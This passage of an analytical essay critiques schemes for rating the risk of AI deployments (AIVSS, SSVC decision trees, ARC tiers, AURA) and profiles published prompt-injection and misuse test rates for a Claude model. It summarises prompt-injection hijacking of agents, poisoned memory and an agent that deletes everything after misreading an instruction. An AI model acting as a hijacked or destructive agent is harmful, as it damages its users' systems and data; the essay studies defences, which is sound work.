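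The double counting doesn't change the result in this example. The score would still round to 9.9 if the rater left Tools out of the sum, because the base of 9.4 is only 0.6 points below the maximum of 10. Double counting matters more when the base score is in the middle of the scale, further from 10. In the logging calculation, the missing entries lower the integrity value in the base score and then count again under Opacity, which adds about 0.2 points on every interface.

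The problem is harder to avoid when comparing interfaces. The calculation above used a base score of 5.3 for all four deployments, so only the agent's features could change the result. But a rater who followed the CVSS instructions for a flaw such as susceptibility to prompt injection would give each interface its own impact values. If chat scored 5.3 and the coding agent 9.4, the CVSS gap would be 4.1 points. AIVSS would raise those scores to 6.2 and 9.9, reducing the gap to 3.7 points. When CVSS already accounts for the interface, adding the agent's features therefore narrows the difference they were meant to show.

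Raters could prevent double counting by scoring the base as if the flaw were in a plain chatbot and leaving everything else to the factors. But for impact on subsequent systems, OWASP recommends that raters consider every system the compromised agent can reach through its tools and its links to other agents.

*SkillVetBench* (2026), which scores add-on skills for agents, gives less weight to two of its five dimensions because they tend to rise and fall with the CVSS impact metrics. This reduces the overlap without requiring raters to imagine a different deployment.

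Safeguards can also count twice. A sandbox lowers Autonomy from 1 to 0.5 and might also qualify as a mitigation. Strict guardrails lower Non-determinism in the same way. The rubric doesn't require raters to count a safeguard in only one place.

### Equal weights for unlike factors

AIVSS gives every factor the same weight. Requiring a person to approve each of the coding agent's actions lowers Autonomy from 1 to 0 and the score from 8.9 to 8.5. Making the agent's output perfectly repeatable, while leaving it unsupervised, also lowers the score to 8.5. Few security teams would consider these changes equally useful, particularly since an agent with repeatable output can still be hijacked.

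OWASP evidently doesn't think the factors matter equally either. Its document has a table of the factors that most influence each of the ten risks. For tool misuse, they are Autonomy, Tools and Language. The formula doesn't use this table, so a point for Persistence adds as much to a tool-misuse score as a point for Tools.

A plain sum also can't account for factors that are dangerous only in combination. Long-term memory is a modest concern in a chatbot that nobody else can write to, but a greater one in an agent with payment tools, as in the example of the supplier's poisoned document. AIVSS adds the same half-point or point for memory in both cases. *KYA* (2026), a system for scoring and controlling agents that builds on AIVSS version 0.5, raises the score when certain factors occur together, though it doesn't claim that the mathematics is new.

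Some evidence suggests that exact weights matter less than one might expect. *SkillVetBench* replaced its weights with equal ones in a sensitivity test, and the result shifted by less than 1%. But its original weights were only 2 and 1.5, so the test covered a small change and doesn't show what would happen if Autonomy had five times the weight of Context.

The rubric values put "partial" (0.5) exactly halfway between "none" (0) and "full" (1), but nothing in the rubric justifies that spacing. If "partial" were worth 0.3, the three levels would stay in the same order, but the help desk assistant's *F* would fall from 4.5 to 3.1 and its score from 7.4 to 6.7, moving it from High to Medium. Chat and the API would no longer tie, scoring 5.8 and 6.0 respectively.

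OWASP acknowledges that its scores are ordinal and warns against averaging them. Yet its formula subtracts an ordinal CVSS score from 10, multiplies the remainder by a sum of ordinal ratings and adds the result to the CVSS score. The advice to rely on bands doesn't fix this, because the same arithmetic determines a flaw's band, as the help desk assistant example shows. For this reason, an unsigned tool called *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization* uses the ten factors but sorts and groups the results instead of calculating with them. OWASP is also drafting a decision-tree companion to AIVSS.

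### What the mitigation factor does to the floor

OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor", but the final score can fall below it because *M* multiplies the whole score. Strong mitigation lowers the tool-misuse example from 9.9 to 6.6, below the flaw's CVSS score of 9.4. It also lowers the coding agent with the logging flaw from 8.9 to 6.0, below the unprotected chat window's 6.2.

An agent in a sealed sandbox could well be safer than an unprotected chat service, so that order isn't absurd in itself. The more serious problem is that the rater's choice among three mitigation levels caps the severity band. The highest possible score is 6.7 with strong mitigation and 8.3 with partial mitigation. So whatever the flaw or the agent, "strong" safeguards rule out a High or Critical rating, and "partial" safeguards rule out a Critical one.

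The mitigation factor *M* has only three possible values and can lower the score by at most a third. Real safeguards vary more widely. Those Anthropic tested in July stopped anywhere from very few to nearly all of the hijacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

OWASP says it stops at 0.67 because no safeguard can anticipate everything a non-deterministic agent might do. It calls the value provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work. Better data would help set the value, but it would not restore the floor, because multiplying by anything less than 1 can take the result below the base score.

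One possible fix is to apply *M* only to the uplift. The coding agent would then score 7.7 and the tool-misuse example 9.8, and neither could fall below its base score. But a safeguard that blocks the flaw itself would get almost no credit when the base score is high. CVSS accounts for such safeguards in its environmental metrics, but the AIVSS formula uses only the base score. The formula also has no factor for the value of the data. Two coding agents with identical permissions get the same *F* even if one maintains a hobby website and the other a payroll system. The rater would have to find a way to express the difference in the CVSS impact values.

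In OWASP's goal-manipulation example, an attacker gradually steers a long-running assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw scores 2.1, and the assistant's features add 5.0. OWASP advises owners to treat such a large uplift as a sign that the agent is the main problem, and to limit its memory, tools or autonomy. This is especially sensible for prompt injection, which may never have a complete patch.

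However, an owner who wants a lower score has more to gain from arguing about the mitigation than from following that advice to restrict the agent. To bring the coding agent down from High to Medium, its owner would have to cut *F* from 8.0 to 3.5, which would leave it with fewer agent features than the help desk assistant. If the owner leaves the agent's powers unchanged but convinces an assessor that the existing safeguards are strong, the score falls to 6.0.

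### Whether raters would agree

Aviv and colleagues tested this independently in their work on payment agents. Eight participants from universities and industry rated 25 selected threats on the 11 CVSS base metrics and the ten agent factors. All eight rated the same five threats, and each also rated one of two batches of ten. The researchers calculated scores from these ratings and checked whether the resulting bands matched those from one person's earlier rating.

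They matched in 111 of 120 ratings, or 92.5%. Two participants rating the same threat chose the same band about 92% of the time. Agreement was also measured with two statistics that correct for chance, on which 1 is perfect. Gwet's AC2 was 0.984, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.802, with a 95% interval from 0.520 to 0.978. Both gave substantial credit when raters were only one band apart. The difference probably reflects an uneven spread of threats across the bands, which affects AC2 less.

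This is much better agreement than Wunder and colleagues found for individual CVSS metrics, but the two results aren't directly comparable. People can disagree about several metrics and still end up in the same band, especially when a formula averages 21 answers into one number. The researchers also fixed the architecture for each threat, gave the participants two practice examples, and added rules that aren't in OWASP's rubric, such as reserving Non-determinism for attacks that depend on a decision by the model.

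The study used version 0.5, so it doesn't directly test the current formula. In version 0.8, a disagreement over the base score would have almost no effect on a coding agent's final score but would carry over almost in full to a chatbot's. Agreement on bands might look better than in the study simply because so many scores would be Critical. The researchers also set *T* and *M* themselves, so the participants never judged safeguards, and in the current version that judgement can change a score more than any other.

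*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) suggests how hard it would be to rate mitigation consistently. Two assessors used the same evidence to rate the strength of controls from 0 to 3. Across 30 cases, they gave the same rating 60% of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. Many of the disagreements concerned controls that were documented but not visibly enforced, and AIVSS raters have to make the same distinction between partial and strong mitigation. A one-level difference could change the severity band. The coding agent scores 8.9, 7.4 or 6.0 depending on *M*, and the drop from 7.4 to 6.0 takes it from High to Medium.

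OWASP's worked examples also depart from its rubric. Under the rubric, an agent that can write and run code should get 1 for Self-modification. The agent in the tool-misuse example can do both but gets 0.5, on the grounds that it doesn't run *self-modifying* code in this scenario. In the memory example, a public relations agent gets 1 for Self-modification because it retrieves text from a poisoned database. The rubric reserves a Language score of 1 for agents whose prompts drive tool calls, but the goal-manipulation example gives that score to an assistant that gets 0 for Tools. Scoring that assistant's Language as 0.5 would lower the result from 7.1 to 6.7 and change its band from High to Medium.

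Some of these inconsistencies arise because it is unclear what the factors describe. Under the scale, a factor's score depends on whether the agent has a characteristic, but in the examples it often depends on whether that characteristic plays a part in the attack. In the supply-chain example, a compromised software library takes over the agent's computer when the agent starts, and the agent gets 0 for Language and Context because the attack doesn't use them. It also gets 0 for Self-modification, although that is the factor highlighted for supply-chain risk in OWASP's table of influential factors.

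If the factors describe the agent, a company can calculate *F* once for each deployment and reuse it for every flaw. The four-interface calculation used this reading. If the factors describe the attack instead, *F* changes from flaw to flaw, so an interface such as a chat window has no single *F*.

Even perfect agreement would not show that the scores are valid. Testing their validity would require better incident records on AI deployments than the public ones.

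### Harm without a flaw to score

AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, which requires a flaw in a system. If a coding agent writes malware at its user's request, no component has malfunctioned in the sense CVSS means, and the victim is a third party, so the CVSS vector has no vulnerable system to describe. AIVSS is therefore much better suited to rating attacks in which an outsider hijacks an agent than deliberate misuse by the agent's user.

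One published example crosses this line. An attacker uses an internet-connected agent and a deepfake of someone else to extort money from a chief executive. The example scores 9.3, but most of the factors describe the attacker's agent, including its voice and video tools and its ability to hide the deception. It's hard to say which flaw the victim's company should fix, or how it could restrict the attacker's agent.

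An agent's honest mistakes are just as awkward to score, because the CVSS metrics assume an attacker. OWASP's description of tool misuse includes an agent that mistakes an instruction to clear a cache for an instruction to delete everything, which requires no attacker. A rater could treat the lack of a confirmation step as the flaw and invent an attacker to go with it, but two raters would probably invent different ones.

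AIVSS can also produce a high score when there is no flaw. If a rater entered a base score of 0 for the coding agent, AIVSS would return 7.8, because the agent's features add most of the points available between the base score and 10. In practice nobody should score a flaw that does nothing, but the example shows how little a powerful agent's score depends on the flaw. This helps explain OWASP's warning that patching a minor flaw without restricting the agent "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". The warning applies only while some of the flaw remains, since a complete patch would leave nothing to score.

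For the same reason, an interface with no known flaws has no AIVSS score, however dangerous it might be. OWASP recommends that a committee use the scores and its own judgement to classify each agent as High, Moderate or Low risk before release. OWASP doesn't explain how to turn the scores for individual flaws into one class for the whole agent, and it rules out averaging the scores. Using the worst score instead wouldn't help much with a new product that nobody has tested.

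The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a separate CVSS-style scale for jailbreaks. It rates each jailbreak by how much capability it gives the user, how broad its scope is and how easily people can deploy it (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A coding agent could have an AIVSS score for each known flaw and a separate grade for each known jailbreak, but its owner would still need another way to rate the damage it might do by mistake.

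## Tiers, decision trees and profiles instead of a single number

A firm that gets an AIVSS score of 8.9 for its coding agent still has to decide whether to release the agent to its staff, restrict what it can reach, add a safeguard, or re-test it because the last results are out of date. Separate ratings for each interface are worth the effort only if they change decisions like these, and some rating formats make that easier than others.

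A tier is a class, such as High Risk, with required controls. A decision tree is a short series of questions whose answers lead to an action. A profile is a table of evidence that isn't combined into a single score.

| Format | Release | Restrict | Add a safeguard | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Needs a cut-off | Doesn't show which permission to remove | Lowers the score, if the formula allows for it | No expiry date |
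| Tier | Can require a sign-off | Shows which property set the tier | Comes with a list of controls | After a change in tools or setting |
| Decision tree | One of the outcomes | One of the outcomes | One of the outcomes | One of the outcomes |
| Profile | The reader decides | Lists the reachable actions | Gives rates with and without it | Has an expiry date and visible gaps |

### How SSVC reaches a decision

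Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) came from the Software Engineering Institute, whose researchers had criticised the arithmetic in CVSS. Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2019) proposed a set of decision trees in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response* and invited others to test them. An analyst answers a few questions (decision points) about a flaw and follows the tree to a priority. *What is SSVC?*, from CERT/CC, the institute's coordination centre for software flaws, lists four priorities for companies that write or run software: Defer, Scheduled, Out-of-cycle and Immediate.

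Suppliers who write a patch and deployers who install it use different trees because they face different risks. If a product includes a flawed library but never calls the faulty part, the product's maker can probably wait, while the library's developer will want a patch quickly. At one decision point in their tree, System Exposure, deployers assess each system separately for how easily an attacker could reach it from the internet.

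CISA's (2022) version has four decision points. They cover whether attackers are exploiting the flaw (no, only a public demonstration exists, or yes), whether they can automate the attack (no or yes), how much control it gives them (partial or total), and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's mission and to public well-being (low, medium or high). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations, each with one of four outcomes. Track and Track* mean fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, with closer monitoring for Track*. Attend means fixing it sooner, and Act means fixing it as soon as possible, with senior leaders involved. If attackers are exploiting a flaw that gives them total control but can't automate the attack, the outcome is Track if the system's importance is low, Attend if it is medium and Act if it is high.

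SSVC avoids arithmetic because its values are ordinal. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* points out that subtracting "public demonstration" from "active exploitation" is meaningless. People agree on an outcome for every combination of values, one row at a time, instead of using a formula. A team that tolerates more risk can change the outcome in a single row, such as row 16, and another team can see where the two differ.

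The drawback of a decision tree is that it can have only a few questions. CERT/CC suggests that a tree with four outcomes may be too big once it has more than 60 combinations of answers, and one of its early trees had 225. A tree with the ten AIVSS factors, at three values each, would have 59,049.

CISA's definitions also partly settle where an attack's success rate belongs in a rating, which CVSS left open. An attack with a small chance of total control counts as partial impact if the attacker can't reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. If one injection in 200 hijacks an agent, the impact would be partial for an attacker who can get only one email through and total for one who can send thousands.

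*On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) warns that SSVC may work less well where its roles overlap. An AI developer that runs its own chat product, for example, is both supplier and deployer. It could use the supplier tree to decide how urgently to change the model and the deployer tree to decide whether to change the product in the meantime.

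### A small tree for AI deployments

Here is a tree for someone who is about to deploy a model. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it. It has three questions:

- What is the worst thing the deployment could do before a person sees it: nothing, something the owner can undo, or something nobody can undo? The answer includes whatever other software does with the model's output. Leaked data counts as impossible to undo.
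- Does the model read text that outsiders can write?
- Has a control outside the model, such as an approval step or a sandbox, held in tests of this model version with the same tools? A control that failed its test counts as no control.

| Worst unseen effect | Outsiders' text | Control held | Control untested | No control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes or no | Release | Release | Release |
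| Can be undone | No | Release | Release | Add a safeguard |
| Can be undone | Yes | Release | Re-test | Add a safeguard |
| Can't be undone | No | Release | Re-test | Add a safeguard |
| Can't be undone | Yes | Release | Restrict | Restrict |

The results for the four deployments in the AIVSS example are below. The plain API has two rows because its result depends on the customer's program.

| Deployment | Worst unseen effect | Outsiders' text | Control | Outcome |
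|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Nothing | If the user pastes it | Makes no difference | Release |
| Plain API, a person reads each answer | Nothing | Possibly | Makes no difference | Release |
| Plain API, the customer runs an unattended agent | Can't be undone | Yes | The developer doesn't know | Restrict |
| Help-desk assistant | Can't be undone | Yes | Untested | Restrict |
| Coding agent with production credentials | Can't be undone | Yes | None | Restrict |

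The help-desk assistant gets the same outcome as the coding agent because it can look up any customer's record and might reveal one customer's details to another. If its owner limits each lookup to the customer who opened the ticket, the worst effect is a wrong entry that staff can correct, and the outcome changes to Re-test. The coding agent's owner could remove its production credentials and give it a copy of the code without secrets, which would change the outcome to Add a safeguard. Under AIVSS, the owner had more to gain from persuading an assessor that the existing safeguards were strong, but here that argument can't change the outcome without a test.

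An API deployment is harder to rate with a decision tree because the developer can't make one reasonable assumption about thousands of customers. SSVC normally has no "unknown" value, and CISA tells analysts to pick the most reasonable assumption based on past events. The developer would do better to publish the tree and let each customer answer the first question.

The tree fails on the earlier example of the chat window that advises a million customers a year about their medicines. The outcome is Release because a person reads every answer, but many of those customers couldn't spot a dangerous mistake. A pharmacy would need a fourth question about the stakes of the advice, similar to CISA's question about public well-being. If that question had three possible answers, the number of combinations would rise from 18 to 54, close to CERT/CC's limit. The tree also leaves out misuse by the user,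 which the model's developer would have to consider in a separate tree before release. The word "held" also depends on a numerical judgement, since someone has to decide how many attempts a control must withstand.

### Whether SSVC users agree

The best direct evidence comes from a small pilot of an early version, described in CERT/CC's *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*. Six analysts rated nine flaws, once as the supplier and once as the deployer. The pilot measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

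Agreement, measured by kappa, was high on whether attackers were exploiting a flaw (0.81), fairly high on technical impact (0.68) and lower on exposure (0.48). It was very low on the effect on the organisation's mission (0.15) and on safety (0.12), although those two questions had five possible answers each, which makes agreement harder. Kappa for the final priority was only 0.23 for suppliers and 0.30 for deployers.

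Five of the six analysts were SSVC's authors, so outsiders might well agree less with one another. The analysts also worked from identical information sheets, which removed any disagreement about the facts, but they had no guidance on how to choose between values. CERT/CC made about ten changes after the pilot but didn't repeat the experiment, so the pilot doesn't show how well the revised trees work.

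The analysts agreed on questions with a public answer and disagreed about how much a failure would hurt a particular organisation. Raters using the small tree for AI deployments should easily agree on whether a model reads outsiders' text. They would probably disagree about whether the owner can undo an effect, and that answer often decides the outcome.

One contested answer can also change how much work a tree creates. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) applied CISA's tree to 600 flaws in Microsoft products. The three most urgent categories held 8, 13 and 37 flaws when they assumed the affected systems had medium importance, and more than half of the 600 when they assumed high importance. A firm that overstates its own importance would therefore lose most of the tree's benefit.

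Koscinski and colleagues also found almost no agreement beyond chance between SSVC, CVSS, EPSS and a fourth system. The systems measure different things, so their disagreement isn't a fault in itself, but a firm's choice of system can determine what it fixes first. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, found a similar level of disagreement on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power grid network attacked in 2015. They suggest combining systems, but one of their two proposals, a weighted composite score, would bring back the arithmetic that SSVC avoids.

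Software could answer some of the questions, but the evidence on this comes from older models. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) had four language models rate 384 flaws and compared the results with labels based on CISA's data. Only one model reached even "fair" agreement, and all four tended to overstate the risk. The four included Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, which are far weaker than current models, so repeating the test could give very different results.

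### Tiers and the ARC framework

Autonomy is a natural basis for tiers because it separates an assistant that suggests actions from an agent that takes them. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026, the rater chooses one of five autonomy levels, ranging from one where the user directs every action to one where the user can only watch. The rater also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on 12 dimensions, including system reach, reversibility and data sensitivity. A 3 on any dimension, or the highest autonomy level, puts the agent in Tier 3 (High Risk).

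The aim is to keep an average from hiding one dangerous property. The framework's example of a decision-support tool averages 1.42, but it is in Tier 3 because some of these tools handle regulated data. ARC also calculates the average, supposedly to separate Low from Medium, but the average can't affect the result because Tier 1 requires a 1 on every dimension and a single 2 is enough for Tier 2.

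Coding assistants get four deployment models of their own.

| Deployment model | Expected tier |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete that only suggests code | Tier 1 |
| Agent that changes files with approval | Tier 2 |
| Agent that works for 30 minutes or more and may skip approvals | Tier 2 or 3 |
| Agent connected to production, cloud or regulated systems | Tier 3 |

This is close to a rating for each interface, and the order is sensible. But the deployment model doesn't enter the calculation, and the framework's own example contradicts the table. Its autocomplete tool is in Tier 2 because it remembers the session and can see confidential source code. Most useful assistants do both, so few would be in Tier 1. None of the framework's seven example agents is in Tier 1, and four are in Tier 3. A firm would have trouble using the tiers to decide which of its agents to look at first.

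Taking the highest value also makes a tier sensitive to mistakes. If a rater has an independent 5% chance of wrongly entering a 3 on each of the 12 dimensions, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, and one is enough to put a harmless agent in Tier 3. A score that is too low can also change the tier. ARC says transaction agents can execute purchases and payments, but its example scores them 1 for action authority, the value for read-only or advisory systems. Scoring them 3, the value for full authority over transactions, would move them from Tier 2 to Tier 3.

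Tiers lead directly to action. Tier 3 brings controls such as outside validation and continuous monitoring, and possibly board approval. ARC also calls for reassessing an agent when its tools, capabilities or setting change. An owner who wants a lower tier can see which dimensions scored 3 and has to change all of them.

### Schemes that use a formula

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025), a framework for rating an agent's individual actions, by contrast combines its ratings into a single score. A language model, with help from a person where needed, scores an action from 0 to 1 on dimensions such as privacy and consent, and a weighted average then gives a result out of 100. In the paper's sample settings, the system automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies mitigations between 30 and 60, and passes anything higher to a person.

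Averaging can hide a severe risk on one dimension, a problem that ARC's rule prevents. If an action scores 1.0 for reversibility, the worst possible value, and 0.1 on four other dimensions of equal weight, its overall score is 28 and the system approves it. Satta Chiris and Mishra also measure how unevenly the risk is spread, and this action would score 72 out of 100 for concentration. That should prompt a review, but the sample thresholds use only the average.

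The Degree of Autonomy score, from Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, is meant for banks. The rater enters the impact of a failure (*I*, from 1 to 10), the agent's autonomy (*A*, from 1 to 5) and a total for its tools (*T*). Each tool adds between 0.5, for reading internal data, and 5, for an irreversible action such as a wire transfer, and *T* stops at 20. The score is:

*R* = 0.6 × *I* × *A* + 0.4 × *T*

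Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, those that score at least 15.2 but below 28.5 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. Tier 1 is the riskiest here, the reverse of ARC, so "a Tier 1 agent" is ambiguous unless the scheme is named.

Narayanan and Nagaraj capped *T* so that a long list of harmless tools couldn't make an agent look dangerous. The number of tools alone can still raise an agent's tier if its other scores are high enough, although they say it never can. An agent with *I* = 5 and *A* = 5 scores 15.0 without tools, which puts it in Tier 3. Adding two tools for reading internal data raises its score to 15.4 and moves it to Tier 2.

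Approval has a much larger effect. If a person approves every action, *A* is 1, and even an agent with the highest impact and a full set of irreversible tools scores only 14, in the least risky tier. This rating relies heavily on the judgment of a person who may be approving actions all day.

None of the three schemes reports a test with independent raters or a comparison with incidents. ARC gives illustrative scores for seven types of agent and lists subjectivity as a limitation. AURA has one sample case, an agent that signs up for websites. The Degree of Autonomy score comes with a simulation of 17 invented agents, which shows that the calculation runs as intended but can't show whether agents with high scores would cause more harm.

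### A profile of Claude Opus 5

A profile lists the evidence without combining it. Claude Opus 5 is a good example because Anthropic published unusually full results for it in July 2026, although the company has since released Opus 5.5. The rates below come from the earlier sections on refusals and hijacking. The uncertainty column gives 95% ranges calculated from the published counts. An empty cell means the published results contain no figure or too little detail to calculate one.

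| Interface | Route to harm | Reachable actions | Measured rate | Uncertainty | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (claude.ai) | Misuse | None directly | 98.54% harmless responses, production classifiers off | | |
| Chat (claude.ai) | Injection | None directly | | | |
| Plain API | Misuse | Whatever the customer's program does | 96.34% harmless responses, no system prompt, production classifiers off | | |
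| Plain API | Injection | Whatever the customer's program does | | | |
| Tool use (desktop) | Misuse | Whatever the desktop account allows | 93.75% of 112 tasks refused | 88–97% | |
| Tool use (desktop) | Injection | Whatever the desktop account allows | 1 of 14 scenarios breached in 200 attempts each, with or without probes | 1–31% | |
| Tool use (browser) | Injection | Clicks, forms and downloads | 11 of 129 breached in 10 attempts each, no safeguards | 5–15% | |
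| Tool use (browser) | Injection | Clicks, forms and downloads | 0 of 129 breached in 10 attempts each, auto mode on | Up to 2.3% | |
| Code execution | Misuse | Whatever the account and sandbox allow | 89.00% refused, 61 requests run 10 times each | | |
| Code execution | Injection | Whatever the account and sandbox allow | 13 of 40 breached in 200 attempts each, no safeguards | 20–48% | |
| Code execution | Injection | Whatever the account and sandbox allow | 4 of 40 breached in 200 attempts each, probes on | 4–23% | |
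| All | The model's own mistakes | As above | | | |

Someone deploying the browser agent can see from this that auto mode is worth having. For the coding agent, the probes helped, but attackers still breached a tenth of the scenarios. There is no row for coding with auto mode, so that is the obvious next thing to test. The desktop range is too wide to conclude that the desktop is safer than coding. The results also don't cover mistakes an agent makes without an attacker, and a single score would have hidden that gap.

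The ranges cover only chance variation, not changes in the test, and they treat the scenarios as a random sample of real deployments, which they aren't. The September coding result for Opus 5, with 27 of 40 scenarios breached, is well outside the July range.

An expiry date would have helped. A fixed period such as 90 days is easy to administer, but it would have kept the July coding figure valid for too long. Under a better rule, a result would also expire whenever the developer changes the model, the default safeguards or the harness. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's strict version of this approach, an agent whose underlying model has changed is suspended until it passes its tests again. A firm that relies on an agent every day might prefer to keep it running with fewer permissions during the re-test.

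### The case against profiles

Profiles are hard to compare. If one vendor's agent does better in coding and another's in the browser, neither profile is better overall. A buyer who uses only one of those interfaces can ignore the other rating, but a large company that uses both still has to choose one vendor. It will end up weighting the ratings, probably in private and without much thought. A published formula would at least let others see and criticise the weights.

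Experience with CVSS also suggests that readers will reduce a profile to a number. A CVSS vector is a kind of profile and normally appears beside the score, yet many security teams use only the score. People buying AI agents will probably be no more patient. A hurried reader might average the percentages in the Opus 5 table, even though some are refusal rates and others are breach rates.

Developers could also exploit the format by running only the tests they expect to do well on and leaving the other cells blank. A developer that published a bad result would then look worse than one that published nothing. To prevent this, buyers would have to treat an empty cell as a reason to restrict or test the deployment, and few will do so unless a regulator or insurer requires it.

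These objections are strong against a profile on its own, but weaker if each deployer uses the profile to answer the questions in a decision tree. The tree turns the table into an action instead of a number, using a rule that anyone can inspect. Two firms can reach different outcomes from the same evidence because they have given the agent different permissions. Buyers can also compare vendors more easily by checking which agents reach "Release" in their intended deployment. Much as in CVSS, the developer supplies test results and the deployer supplies facts about the installation.

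### Testing whether teams agree

Any scheme should pass two tests before people rely on it. In the first, teams rate the same deployments without seeing each other's answers. Suppose two teams apply the small tree to 40 deployments and get these invented results.

| | Team B: Release | Team B: Re-test | Team B: Add a safeguard | Team B: Restrict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Team A: Release** | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
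| **Team A: Re-test** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| **Team A: Add a safeguard** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| **Team A: Restrict** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| **Total** | 12 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 40 |

The teams agree on 10 + 4 + 4 + 9 = 27 deployments, or 67.5%. Some of that would happen by luck. Each team chose "Release" for 12 of the 40, so if they had chosen at random in those proportions, both would have picked it for 12/40 × 12/40, or 9%, of deployments. The same calculation for the other outcomes gives 5%, 4% and 7.5%, for a total of 25.5%. Cohen's kappa, the version of the statistic for two raters, is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the teams achieved:

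κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.675 − 0.255) ÷ (1 − 0.255) = 0.56

With only 40 deployments, the 95% range is roughly 0.37 to 0.76. There is no accepted pass mark, so whoever runs the test should set one in advance. In the table, the teams never split between "Release" and "Restrict", which would be the most damaging disagreement, and most of their differences are between neighbouring outcomes.

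The choice of test deployments matters as much as the formula. Suppose the two teams rate 40 agents. Both choose "Restrict" for 36 of them, and each also chooses it for two that the other would release. They agree 90% of the time, but chance alone would give 90.5%, so kappa is slightly below zero. A scheme that puts nearly everything in its top class can therefore produce high agreement without distinguishing between deployments. Tests should include deployments that differ only in their interface or permissions.

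CERT/CC's pilot is a good template because it measured agreement on each question as well as on the outcome, which showed where the definitions needed work. A better version would use teams that had no part in designing the scheme. They would first rate deployments from identical information and then investigate the deployments themselves, since raters in practice often disagree about the facts. The same teams should rate some deployments again months later, because many CVSS users in the earlier survey contradicted their own ratings.

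### Testing against incidents

The second test compares ratings with later incidents, because teams could all agree on a rating and still be wrong. Raters record and date their ratings before any incidents occur. Participating firms then report how many incidents each deployment has and how much it is used. If the scheme works, deployments with worse ratings should have more frequent or more costly incidents for the same amount of use.

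This test can mislead when firms act on the ratings. If they restrict every agent rated "Restrict", those agents may have few incidents, which would make the rating look wrong. One remedy is to rate a group of existing deployments without telling their owners, though withholding a rating would be hard to justify if it revealed a serious danger. Another is to compare deployments that received the same rating, some whose owners acted on it and some whose owners didn't, while allowing for other likely differences between careful owners and the rest.

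The scheme should also predict incidents better than a simple rule, such as rating any agent that can run code as high risk and everything else as low. Buyers can apply that rule for free, so a scheme that predicts no better only adds paperwork.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) shows that evidence can be weak even with many incidents. It compared an expert ranking of types of risk, not ratings of deployments, with a large collection of incidents involving language models. Kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the result is compatible with no agreement. One person made the final classification of the 1,200 reference incidents, overruling the consensus of the AI models on 553 of them. A test of deployment ratings would need at least two people to classify each incident without knowing the deployment's rating.

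It would also need many deployments. Suppose one group of agents rated "Release" has two incidents in a year, and an equally large and busy group rated "Restrict" has six. If the groups were equally risky, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 29% of the time. Few firms will have enough incidents of their own to tell whether the groups differ in risk, so most would have to pool their records, perhaps through an insurer.
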